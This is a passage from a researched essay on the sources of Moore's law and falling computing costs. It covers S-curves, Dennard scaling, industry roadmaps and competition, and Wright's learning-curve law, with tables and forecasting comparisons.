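People who draw a series of S-curves today already know which technologies won, so they include the transistor and leave out whatever failed. This makes a successor look more dependable than it would have looked at the time. A fairer test is how well people at the time predicted the successor.

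Kurzweil made such a forecast in 2001, when he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would follow. His date was close, since growth in transistor density has slowed markedly since 2020. Manufacturers have also started to build upwards. They use silicon transistors, but Kurzweil's list included three-dimensional silicon, so he was at least partly right. However, he also expected the new technology to keep growth accelerating, and the growth rates of CPUs and GPUs since 2001 do not support this.

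Kurzweil's account of the transistor fits the dates less well. Three physicists at Bell Telephone Laboratories made the first one at the end of 1947, when electronic computers were only a few years old and tube machines had most of their development ahead of them. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* describes an electronics industry that neither sought nor expected a fundamental technical change at the time, though one laboratory may have seen further than the industry as a whole. Kurzweil could also answer that the limits of tubes explain why computer makers adopted transistors in the 1950s, even if they do not explain the invention. That is reasonable, but if the transistor was not invented because tubes were reaching their limits, a suitable replacement may not exist the next time a technology reaches its own.

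The earlier replacement of relays by tubes fits even less well. In Nordhaus's data, tube computers begin only three years after relay computers, which is hardly long enough for relay computers to level off, although relays themselves were much older. Tube and transistor machines overlap from 1956 to 1961. Such overlap seems to be common. *Demystifying Disruption*, which covers 36 technologies in seven markets, found that rival technologies often coexist and can overtake each other more than once.

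Changes in the growth rate do not line up neatly with changes in hardware either. The clearest acceleration after the war came around 1985, well after the microprocessor had arrived, and no new kind of switch accounts for it. Any acceleration can be attributed afterwards to a technology entering the steep part of its S-curve, as a defender could do here with the microprocessor.

Sood and colleagues tested the shape of the curves by collecting the best commercial performance of 25 technologies, including displays, printers, batteries and data storage, and using the earlier years to forecast the last five. Their own model, in which performance stays flat and then jumps at irregular intervals, had a median error of 0.20 on their main measure. An S-shaped logistic curve had an error of 0.27, and an exponential curve 0.45. Assuming no further change gave 0.24, which beat both smooth curves. Five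 years is a short test, and none of the 25 technologies is a processor. Still, the result suggests that S-curves are poor at predicting when the next replacement will come.

One way to defend the account is to divide silicon into smaller technologies. In Scientific American's 2012 article *Moore's Law*, Mike Mayberry of Intel said the industry had modified its technology every five or seven years for 40 years. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* likewise breaks the density of hard disks into overlapping shorter trends. This is partly right, since chip makers did replace flat transistors with fin-shaped ones when the flat design stopped shrinking. But someone with enough freedom to choose the pieces can divide any smooth curve into S-curves, so the account then fits every history and predicts very little.

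### The missing successor to silicon

In 2012 an industry consortium was tracking about 18 candidates to follow the silicon transistor, and Mayberry saw "no clear winner". Each had a serious problem. Compounds such as gallium arsenide let electrons move faster, but Sam Fuller, chief technology officer of the chip maker Analog Devices, expected them to improve performance by a factor of only two, four or perhaps eight, which is one to three doublings. Graphene, a flat sheet of carbon atoms, conducts extremely well but is hard to switch off. Light carries signals well between chips, but its wavelength is large compared with a transistor, and beams of light do not interact as a logic gate requires.

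Fourteen years later, the leading chips still use silicon transistors. A successor would take years to bring to production. Intel built its first fin-shaped transistor in 2002 and took nine years to get it ready for mass production, even though it was still made of silicon. If a replacement for silicon is going to arrive in the early 2030s, it should probably be visible in advanced development by now.

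Soft Machines suggests a reason for the delay that runs against Kurzweil's argument. CMOS, the standard way of building logic from pairs of silicon transistors, has been so successful that it has crowded out the alternatives. A new technology has to compete from the start with one that manufacturers have refined for decades. Approaching a limit gives people a reason to look for a replacement, but the success that brought them to the limit also makes it harder for a replacement to get started.

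### Why computing had so much room

The replacement of one technology by the next explains little about how far each can improve before it levels off. Silicon improved to an extraordinary degree, partly because computers handle information. "There's no fundamental size or weight to bits," Fuller said. A smaller electric charge can represent a 1 as well as a larger charge can, if the circuit can still distinguish it from a 0.

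Cars and aircraft have no such freedom, because they must carry people. A car has to be big enough for its passengers and has to push air aside. Moore joked that if aircraft had improved like chips, one would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but it would be the size of a shoebox. Carl Anderson, an IBM engineer, cited aircraft as an example of exponential improvement that ended when they reached the speed of sound.

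Chips also consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, which manufacturers print together. If engineers shrink the length and width of each part by 30%, its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was, and about twice as many fit in the same space. Intel's first processor, from 1971, had features of 10,000 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and its chips of 2012 had features of nominally 22 nanometres. Taken at face value, those figures imply a 455-fold reduction in length and about a 200,000-fold reduction in area, or one doubling in density every 2.3 years. Engine designers have no comparable method, since making the cylinders 30% smaller does not double a car's mileage.

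The Technium goes further and argues that lasting exponential improvement occurs only in technologies that scale down. It cites solar panels as a technology that doesn't improve this way, but their cost has fallen roughly exponentially for decades, even though a panel must be large enough to catch sunlight. Room to shrink may explain why computing improved so much faster than most technologies, but exponential improvement can evidently have other causes.

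### Dennard scaling, step by step

Modern chips use a kind of transistor called a MOSFET, in which a gate sits on a thin insulating layer above a channel of silicon. The voltage on the gate controls whether current flows through the channel. If engineers shorten only the channel to make the transistor smaller, the gate begins to lose control of the current. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to avoid this by shrinking everything together.

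Their rule divides every length by a factor *κ* (kappa), including the thickness of the insulator. It divides the voltages by *κ* as well, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by *κ*. The rest follows in a few steps:

- Voltage and distance fall together, so the electric field stays the same and the transistor works as before.
- The current falls by a factor of *κ*.
- Capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by *κ*<sup>2</sup> and thickness by *κ*, so capacitance falls by *κ*.
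- The time to switch is proportional to voltage times capacitance divided by current, so it also falls by *κ*.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls by *κ*<sup>2</sup>. Area falls by the same factor, and the heat from each square millimetre stays constant.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of *κ* for one generation of chips.

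| Quantity | Change | With *κ* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | *κ*<sup>2</sup> | 1.96 |
| Switching time | 1/*κ* | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/*κ*<sup>2</sup> | 0.51 |
| Energy per switch | 1/*κ*<sup>3</sup> | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation thus provided twice as many transistors, and each transistor could switch 1.4 times as often. A chip of the same size could do about 2.7 times as much switching per second with no extra heat and at about the same cost. Dennard and colleagues checked the rule by building transistors at two sizes, a factor of *κ* = 5 apart. When they rescaled the smaller transistor's voltages and currents by five, its behaviour closely matched the larger one's.

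They also found things that did not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals on the chip's wires did not speed up along with the transistors. The more serious problem was leakage, the small current that a transistor still passes when it is nominally off. This current shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage drops below the threshold at which the transistor turns on. The rate depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. At room temperature, cutting the current tenfold requires lowering the gate voltage by at least about 0.06 volts. Lowering the threshold by 0.12 volts can therefore increase leakage about a hundredfold.

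In 1974 this mainly worried designers of memory chips. It became a problem for all chip designers once chips had hundreds of millions of transistors, because they could not keep lowering the threshold voltage, and therefore the supply voltage. With the supply voltage fixed, each generation raises the heat per square millimetre by about 40% if the clock speed stays the same, and roughly doubles it if the clock speed also rises by 40%. By the mid-2000s chips could not get rid of that much extra heat, and clock speeds stopped rising.

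Dennard scaling made shrinking transistors unusually beneficial, but it did not determine how fast computing improved. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that adding more and more transistors without this scaling would eventually melt the chip. That is right in the long run, but the industry could depart from the scaling for years. According to the National Research Council, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s while features shrank from 2 to 0.5 micrometres. By the council's formula, this would have raised the heat per unit of area 16-fold if clock speeds had risen in proportion to the shrinking. Yet those years fall largely within the decade when Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell fastest.

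### Multicore and specialised chips

Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)*, breaks down the roughly million-fold speedup of processors over about 40 years. Clock speed rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, a factor of about 1,300. Processors gained another factor of 4 from handling more bits at once, 10 to 20 from working on several instructions at once, and 32 from multiple cores. Clock speed, which has since stalled, accounted for about ten of the 21 doublings.

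Extra cores could replace only some of that. If 10% of a program has to run one step at a time, 32 cores make it 7.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, a limit given by Amdahl's law. This limit matters much less when the same operation applies to a lot of data, as in graphics or the matrix multiplication that AI models rely on. There, designers can add processing units almost as fast as chips gain room for them.

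Specialised chips take advantage of this by giving up the flexibility of a CPU. In a talk announced by O'Reilly, the computer architect David Patterson noted that ordinary microprocessors had improved by only 3% in the previous year. He expected machine learning chips to improve faster than the yearly doubling Moore originally predicted. Performance rose 200-fold from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, a doubling every 1.2 years, which is fairly close to that rate.

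Some of these gains can be repeated only a few times. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times, and only two more halvings are possible. Soft Machines raises the possibility that specialisation and better packaging will bring diminishing returns for similar reasons, whereas shrinking transistors brought a similar percentage gain again and again.

### How close the limits are

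People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. IBM scientists said in 1978 that it had ten years left, and said the same in 1988, according to The Technium. But forecasts from the 2000s have held up better. In 2007 Moore expected a fundamental limit in ten to fifteen years, between 2017 and 2022.

Soft Machines tracks the smallest area a transistor can occupy, calculated from the spacing of gates and wires. Until 2002, density by this measure doubled about every 2.2 years. Growth then eased slightly, and fin-shaped transistors kept it going for roughly another decade. Growth has clearly levelled off with the newest generation, which manufacturers call "2 nanometre". That name is a marketing label, and the gates of neighbouring transistors are still tens of nanometres apart.

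The industry's 2023 roadmap projects a generation in 2031 that stacks the two transistors of a CMOS pair, roughly doubling density. After that, it projects no further reduction in dimensions, only more layers of circuits. Layers can add many transistors, but ten doublings by this method alone would take 1,024 layers. Adding layers also does not bring the benefits of shrinking. Each layer adds manufacturing steps and produces heat that has to escape through the others.

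The limits on energy are much further away. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. CMOS, the silicon transistor technology in nearly all computers, uses several orders of magnitude more than this per operation. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, efficiency could double about ten more times, and if it is a factor of a million, about twenty. But CMOS is close to some of its own limits and may not achieve many of these doublings, because leakage prevents designers from lowering the voltage far enough.

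### Relays and tubes

Only some of these arguments apply to the early machines. A bit has no minimum size, and this helps with every kind of hardware. It let engineers replace a moving piece of metal with a stream of electrons that did the same job, and make tubes smaller for a time.

The Harvard Mark I and the ENIAC also contained thousands of similar parts, but workers made and connected them one by one. Doubling the number of tubes about doubled both their total cost and how often one burned out. Shrinking a part by 30% did not give the maker a second one almost free, as it does when a manufacturer prints all the parts at once. Dennard's rules describe one kind of transistor, so they do not apply to relays or tubes.

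The fast growth between 1945 and the early 1960s therefore probably came more from replacing one technology with another, and the later growth more from shrinking components. This division fits the history reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the cost of computing fell only somewhat faster in the decade after 1945 than between 1965 and 1975.

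## Industry targets, markets and competition

Moore's law may have come true partly because the industry used it as a plan. If most firms expect the next generation of chips on a certain date, each has a reason to be ready by then, and their combined effort makes the forecast correct. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Moore came to describe his own law that way. In a 1996 remark quoted in Schaller (1996), *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, he said the law "sort of drives itself" because everyone in the industry knew that a firm that didn't keep to its pace would fall behind.

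### Why firms keep to a shared date

Early chip makers built much of their own equipment. Moore remembered a technician at Fairchild who made parts at home on nights and weekends, until the work grew so much that he left to start an equipment company. Chip makers now rely on specialist suppliers, whose machines limit how small a chip's features can be.

A new generation of chips requires many companies to be ready at about the same time. Photolithography machines take so long to develop that toolmakers have to start years before anyone needs them. A chip maker that finishes its factory before the machines arrive has spent a lot of money on a building it can't use, and a toolmaker that finishes early has no customers. Computer designers have to plan for chips that don't exist yet. A shared target date reduces these risks, even if nobody has a good argument for that particular date.

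Expectations can also affect a design directly. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie reports that supercomputer designers broadly agreed from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s on how fast speeds would rise. A typical estimate was tenfold every five years, or a doubling about every 18 months. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he added enough parallel processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

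MacKenzie noticed that the expected rate also held designers back. They could have aimed for a faster machine, but it would have been riskier and more expensive, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million. An expected rate can therefore make progress steadier, because it gives slow firms something to catch up with and makes managers wary of far more ambitious plans. This is a strength of the account, since most others explain the speed of progress better than its smoothness.

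### The race for the 64-kilobit chip

Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Mollick, who interviewed him, argues that competition from Japan later turned the forecast into a pace that firms had to keep.

Before the late 1970s, chip makers competed in many small markets, making many kinds of chip and using at least 11 families of logic circuit. By the end of the decade, almost all the important products used the same basic technology. The market for DRAM memory chips had become huge, and buyers chose mainly on price because one company's chips could replace another's.

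Between 1976 and 1979, five Japanese electronics companies ran a joint research programme to catch up with American firms. Their government contributed about $250 million, or 40% of the cost. When the industry moved to the 64-kilobit DRAM, American firms tried to get ahead by building in techniques they would need for the next generation, the 256-kilobit chip, and almost all of them ran into problems. The Japanese firms upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

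Being first mattered because the cost of each chip fell quickly as a factory made more of them. Early sellers could cut their prices, and latecomers had to match them while their own costs were still high. The Americans lost ground this way by trying to innovate too fast, as would a firm that moved too slowly. In Mollick's view, without foreign rivals the whole generation of chips would have come out late, because too few firms could have supplied the market on time.

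Mollick also plotted the density of 43 DRAM chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and found that it doubled about every 26 months. This is good evidence that the pace was fairly steady while competition was intense. But it cannot show that competition caused the steady pace, because he had no comparable series from a period with one process and few rivals.

### The roadmaps

The loss of the memory market alarmed the US government. In 1987 it agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers with a budget of $200 million a year. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH led to a more formal target, the roadmap, in which chip makers and their suppliers worked out what each step of production would have to achieve and by when.

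SEMATECH's founders held the first roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988, according to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps*. In 1991 a government-backed workshop called MicroTech 2000 considered whether the industry could get about one generation ahead of forecasts by 2000. The participants produced a plan, and the industry generally agreed that it could speed up, but people questioned whether the gain would be worth the money. Moore then chaired a much broader effort, in which about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas in November 1992 to set out the needs of five generations of chips, up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, allotting 35% to lithography and 25% to wiring and etching.

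For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would continue, with chips quadrupling in complexity every three years. Many experts thought this would be too hard. The organisers kept that rate as the official target partly because nobody could agree on how much slower progress would be.

The industry soon beat that target. SEMATECH had decided in 1992 to cut the time between generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still kept them about three years apart, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition adopted a two-year interval for later generations. The Technium quotes Moore as saying of this period, "We changed the slope." He explained that firms wanted to get a bit ahead of the competition.

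The 1997 edition of the roadmap was the last purely American one. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, whose final edition came out in 2016. The engineers' association IEEE has since published the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Its chairman, Paolo Gargini, had also led its predecessor. The industry names chip generations after a single length, and a timetable of names is easy to keep if firms can choose the names. The Chip Letter reports that in 2020 Gargini proposed replacing these names with the actual spacing of gates and wires.

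Flamm credits the roadmap with helping to speed up the industry in the late 1990s, though he also mentions growing competition worldwide. He had been one of the officials behind the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms, so he was not a neutral observer. His figures for yearly price changes, adjusted for quality, do show a large acceleration:

| Product | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
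| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |

The last two rows suggest that the roadmap was only part of the cause. All 11 product types that Flamm lists did better after 1995, including simple components that gain little from finer lines. Something else, such as weaker demand or stronger competition, was probably pushing down prices across the industry. The early arrival of the 250-nanometre generation is better evidence for SEMATECH's influence, because it concerns the technology itself and followed a deliberate decision to speed up. Schaller's *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (2001), a summary of his dissertation on the roadmap, treats it as one important part of a broader industrial arrangement.

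### How sales pay for the next generation

Chipmakers can meet an industry target only if they can afford the factories. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, or every three in some versions. By Schaller's inflation-adjusted figures, the cost rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, doubling every 4.3 years on average. The pace was uneven. One doubling took six years, from 1984 to 1990, and another was expected to take only three, from 1995 to 1998.

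Chipmakers can bear the rising cost of factories because each new factory makes more transistors. Suppose factory costs double every four years, the number of transistors on a wafer doubles every two, and each factory processes the same number of wafers. After four years, a new factory costs twice as much but makes four times as many transistors, so the factory cost per transistor has halved. The owner still has to sell four times as many transistors and bring in about twice as much revenue.

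The Chip Letter describes the result as a virtuous cycle: better chips create a bigger market, and revenue from that market funds the research and factories that produce better chips. Manufacturers can profit from shrinking transistors even without a timetable. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (The Shape of Code, 2022) points out that when a manufacturer doubles the number of transistors on a wafer, it can cut about twice as many chips of the same design from it. The wafer costs much less than twice as much to make. If it costs 20% more, for example, each chip costs 40% less.

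For decades, semiconductor sales grew nearly as fast as the cost of a factory. Spencer and Seidel put sales growth at over 15% a year, while a factory cost that doubles every four years rises by 19% a year. Over 20 years, these rates would multiply sales by about 16 and the cost of a factory by 32, so the same share of sales would pay for about half as many factories. By the mid-1990s, companies had begun to share the cost. IBM was building a factory with Toshiba, and Motorola was building one with Siemens.

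Software provided some of the extra demand. In figures that Schaller reprints, Microsoft's Basic grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later, doubling every 2.9 years. Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million, doubling roughly every 2.1 years. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft counted the lines in successive versions of the company's products and concluded that software had grown even faster than Moore's law. The reprinted figures do not quite support this, but the growth was fast enough to give people a reason to keep buying new computers, and computers used about 60% of the industry's output.

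The high cost of new factories also gave firms a reason to slow down. According to Flamm, people in the industry repeatedly called for longer intervals between generations to improve profits, but no firm acted on this because any that slowed down risked losing to a rival that didn't. This suggests that competition did more than the agreed timetable to keep up the pace. If the timetable alone could control the pace, firms could have agreed on a slower one, though that might have looked like a cartel.

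### What happened when competition changed

Hard disks provide a rough test of how much competition matters. From 1956 to 1991 IBM dominated the market and raised storage density by about 25% a year, a doubling every 3.1 years. That pace was enough to keep its profits high, according to The Technium. In the 1980s new competitors began selling smaller disks that improved much faster. IBM responded in 1990 by ordering its engineers to improve density by 60% a year, a doubling every 1.5 years. By the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year.

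Long-distance communication followed a similar pattern. The cost of sending a given amount of data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated the industry around 1993, and then every 12 months. This is weaker evidence for the effect of competition, because companies also began sending many colours of light down each optical fibre at about the same time. But in both industries, progress was already exponential under weak competition and became several times faster when competition increased. Competition therefore seems to have strongly affected the rate of progress without being the source of its exponential shape.

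A target also needs a technology that can meet it. Car makers could agree to double fuel economy every two years, but after six doublings a car that now gets 25 miles per gallon would have to get 1,600. Batteries have improved more slowly than chips, even though investors would have welcomed faster progress.

Even a good target can be too ambitious for a particular firm. Intel planned to produce its 10-nanometre chips in volume around 2016 but did so only in 2019. It had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as in its previous generation, rather than the usual two times, and too many chips were defective. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved in smaller steps and was producing comparable chips in volume in 2018.

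This is much like the 64-kilobit race, except that the American firm was now the established leader. Intel missed its schedule, but the industry slipped much less because a rival was ready. Fewer rivals can now make up for such a delay, since only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced logic chips. The industry is therefore closer to the situation Mollick describes before Japan's entry, when a few delays could hold up a whole generation of chips.

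### Progress before there was a target

Timing is the most serious problem for the prophecy account. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing was falling fast from 1945, but nobody published a target for chips until 1965. Hard disks were improving exponentially from 1956, long before anyone named a law describing the trend.

Defenders of the account can reply that progress before the war was slow, so only the 20 years from 1945 to 1965 lack a target. Military demand might explain those years. The US Army paid for the ENIAC, and the economist Giovanni Dosi concluded that military and space programmes were essential in guiding the early semiconductor industry. Moore called their effect on the industry "negligible", but he was talking about semiconductors, so his view is weak evidence about the tube computers of the 1940s and 1950s.

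Military money is a plausible reason for fast progress in those years. But the gap is longer than 20 years, because publishing a forecast does not make it a target. If Moore was right that nobody was planning around his law in 1975, the gap is at least 30 years. Mollick finds that people did not closely identify the industry's pace with the law until the mid-1980s. The cost of computing fell more slowly between 1975 and 1985, while the industry was adopting the target, than in any of the three previous decades. This makes it hard to attribute the longer trend to the prophecy, though it doesn't refute the prophecy account for chips, because Nordhaus measured the cost of computing and not the number of components.

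### Why two years

Even if targets and competition kept chip makers moving at the same pace from about 1980, it would still be unclear why they doubled the number of components every two years rather than every year or every five.

Mark Kryder, the chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, suggested to The Technium that steady doubling results from how companies work. Companies take a year or two to design, test, manufacture and market an improvement. He argued that engineers can nearly always make something twice as good in that time, but rarely five or ten times as good. This may be true of disks and chips, but most engineers cannot double their products' performance every two years, so his explanation assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The chip industry also cut the time between generations from three years to two in the 1990s, which would be odd if the normal workings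 of a company fixed the interval.

The Chip Letter argues that the pace had to stay within limits. Firms that tried to go too fast would fail to make the chips, and those that went too slowly would not attract enough buyers to pay for the next factory. That is probably right, but the limits seem wide. The industry kept growing when components doubled every year in the 1960s, and later with both three-year and two-year generations.

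The history of Moore's law suggests that the industry's pace determined the law's doubling rate, at least at first. Moore based his 1975 forecast of slower growth partly on inside knowledge that companies were developing a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, which would leave designers almost no wasted chip space to eliminate. The new memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore's forecast of the new rate was about right, but the slowdown came several years earlier than he predicted.

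His forecast of about two years was also loose enough to fit a range of outcomes. According to Mollick, people settled on the pace they called Moore's law only after seeing how fast memory chips were improving. The target may have helped firms keep to that pace afterwards, but they had reached it for other reasons.

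## Learning from production

The first firms to sell 64-kilobit memory chips could cut their prices because each chip cost them less as they made more. Some engineers and economists think the same effect explains the long fall in the cost of computing. On this view, costs fall because people keep making more of the product, and they fall at a steady rate because production grows at a steady rate.

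### Wright's aircraft

The idea goes back to Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright aircraft company, who published a study of aeroplane costs in 1936. In *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina describes how Wright plotted the cost or labour for each aeroplane against its number in the production sequence. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 aeroplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

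A straight line on such a chart means that cost follows a power law, varying as a fixed power of the number built. If *Z* is cumulative production and *c*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the latest unit is

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>*Z*<sup>−*w*</sup>

This is Wright's law. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*w*</sup>, a factor engineers call the progress ratio. Wright's aeroplanes had a progress ratio of about 80%, so 2<sup>−*w*</sup> = 0.8 and *w* is about 0.32. At that rate, the 1,000th aeroplane costs about 11% as much as the first. The next 20% cut takes another 1,000 aeroplanes, and the one after that takes another 2,000.

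*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* reports that Wright stated his hypothesis for the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far. Using this average instead of the cost of the latest aeroplane makes little difference once many have been built. With *w* = 0.32, the average settles at about 1.5 times the cost of the latest aeroplane, and both fall by 20% each time the total number built doubles.

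Wright gave several reasons for the fall. Workers became more skilled, design changes interrupted them less often, and each machine set-up served more aeroplanes. Better tooling also let the factory use less-skilled workers. Mishina notes that this closely resembles Adam Smith's explanation of how ten workers could make 48,000 pins a day by dividing up the job. Smith was describing economies of scale, the savings from producing at a high rate. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, likewise argues that only one of Wright's explanations clearly involves an organisation learning.

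The distinction matters if production slows. A factory that cuts its output loses its economies of scale, but its engineers keep what they have learned until they forget it or leave.

### Learning on a chip line

Much of the learning on a chip production line concerns yield, the share of finished chips that work. A speck of dust or a misaligned pattern can ruin a chip. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a chip of area *A* has none with probability *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>. For a chip of one square centimetre, an average of one defect per square centimetre gives a yield of 37%. If engineers trace the defects to particular steps and eliminate nine in ten, the yield rises to 90%, and the cost of each working chip falls by about 59%.

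Engineers also improve process control by holding temperatures, layer thicknesses and exposure times closer to their targets. Technicians learn to keep the machines running for more of the day, and they tell toolmakers what to fix in the next model.

All of this has a limit, because yield can't exceed 100%. If a production line starts at 37% yield, better yield can never cut the cost of a chip by more than 63%. The cost of a transistor fell about a hundred-million-fold over the 38 years of data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), so most of that fall must have come from new designs and finer circuit lines. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Applying his law to transistors therefore takes it well beyond what he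 studied.

### Sahal's identity

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law can produce steady exponential improvement over time. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant logarithmic rate *r*, so that *Z* = *Z*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*rt*</sup>. Putting this into Wright's law gives

*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub>(*Z*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*rt*</sup>)<sup>−*w*</sup> = (*c*<sub>0</sub>*Z*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*w*</sup>)*e*<sup>−*wrt*</sup>

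The part in brackets is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate *w* × *r*. A plot of cost against time alone would show Moore's law, a name used broadly in the rest of this section to mean any exponential improvement over time.

The table applies the identity to some of the products in Lafond and colleagues' data. All yearly rates are logarithmic.

| Product | Growth of cumulative production, *r* | *w* | Cost cut per doubling | *w* × *r* | Measured yearly fall in cost |
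|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 58.2% | 0.849 | 44% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DRAM | 63.4% | 0.680 | 38% | 43.1% | 44.6% |
| Hard disks | 60.8% | 0.911 | 47% | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| Solar panels | 31.8% | 0.380 | 23% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Laser diodes | 82.4% | 0.270 | 17% | 22.2% | 29.3% |
| Beer | 14.6% | 0.235 | 15% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

For transistors, cumulative production doubled about every 1.2 years, and cost fell 44% with each doubling. Together these rates imply that cost halved every 1.4 years, which matches the observed rate.

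The close match is weaker support for Wright's law than it looks. The researchers estimated *w* from the same yearly changes in cost and production. When production grows at a nearly constant rate, that estimate is close to the growth rate of cost divided by the growth rate of production, so multiplying it by *r* gives back the growth rate of cost. Any two quantities with steady exponential trends would match this well, even if they were unrelated. The match is poorer for laser diodes because their production grew erratically.

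Cumulative production can grow smoothly even when yearly production does not, because one bad year hardly changes the total of all past years. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth of primary aluminium production typically differed from its average by about 26 percentage points, but the growth of cumulative production differed by only about 4. For transistors, the variation fell only from about 16 points to 12, because production grew so fast that the latest years made up most of the total. Computing hardware is therefore slightly better than most technologies for telling the two laws apart, but still not good.

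Even if Wright's law is right, it explains why the cost of a transistor halved every 1.4 years only in terms of growing production. We would still have to explain why the total number of transistors ever made doubled every 1.2 years.

### Tests against past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well the laws forecast costs. They collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each of six formulas, they picked a past year, fitted the formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

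| Formula | What cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as well as Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close to Wright, but worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Yearly production | Worst over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Yearly and cumulative production | Worse over long periods |
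| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted past data well but forecast badly |

The formulas differed little in accuracy. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Goddard's formula, which models only economies of scale, did worse than Wright's over short periods. This suggests that cumulative production contains some information that yearly production lacks. But Goddard's formula was not much worse, so scale probably matters too.

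Nordhaus's formula could in principle have separated the effects of time and production, but the two had risen together too closely. Nagy and colleagues concluded that distinguishing Wright's law from Moore's would require enough technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, which their database lacked.

Wright's law also had an advantage in this comparison, because its forecasts used actual production figures from the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict production as well, so the narrow win is not very impressive.

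Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 technologies, using yearly changes in cost and production instead of levels. They based each forecast on six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. They too gave Wright's law the true production figures, and again it did only slightly better. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which is mainly about the size of forecast errors, also describes the laws as roughly tied.

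The results for computing hardware are mixed. Yearly changes in the cost of a transistor typically differed from Wright's law by 0.23 on a natural logarithmic scale and from Moore's law by 0.24. For DRAM, both figures were 0.38. For hard disks, Moore's law fitted better, at 0.31 against 0.36 for Wright's law.

The way Lafond and colleagues assembled their data probably makes the laws look more alike than they are. They left out products whose production was not growing. They also had to estimate how much each industry had made before its records began, so they assumed that production had always grown at its later average rate. This assumption is sensible, but it makes cumulative production look more exponential. Most of the figures also came from published studies of learning curves, whose authors may have preferred products that fit such curves.

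### Low prices also cause high production

When costs fall as production rises, the falling costs may be causing the rise in production rather than the reverse. People buy more transistors when they get cheaper, so falling costs would raise production even if nobody learned anything from making them.

Nordhaus published a simple model of this problem in 2014, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use it to explain their own work. Cost falls for two reasons in the model. Outside progress lowers it at a rate *a*, however much anyone produces, and learning lowers it according to Wright's law. Sales also grow for two reasons. They would grow at a rate *d* even at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price adds about *ε*% to them. If production grows exponentially, then

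*r* = (*aε* + *d*) / (1 − *wε*)

and cost falls at the rate *a* + *wr*. A researcher who ignores outside progress will credit all of the fall to learning.

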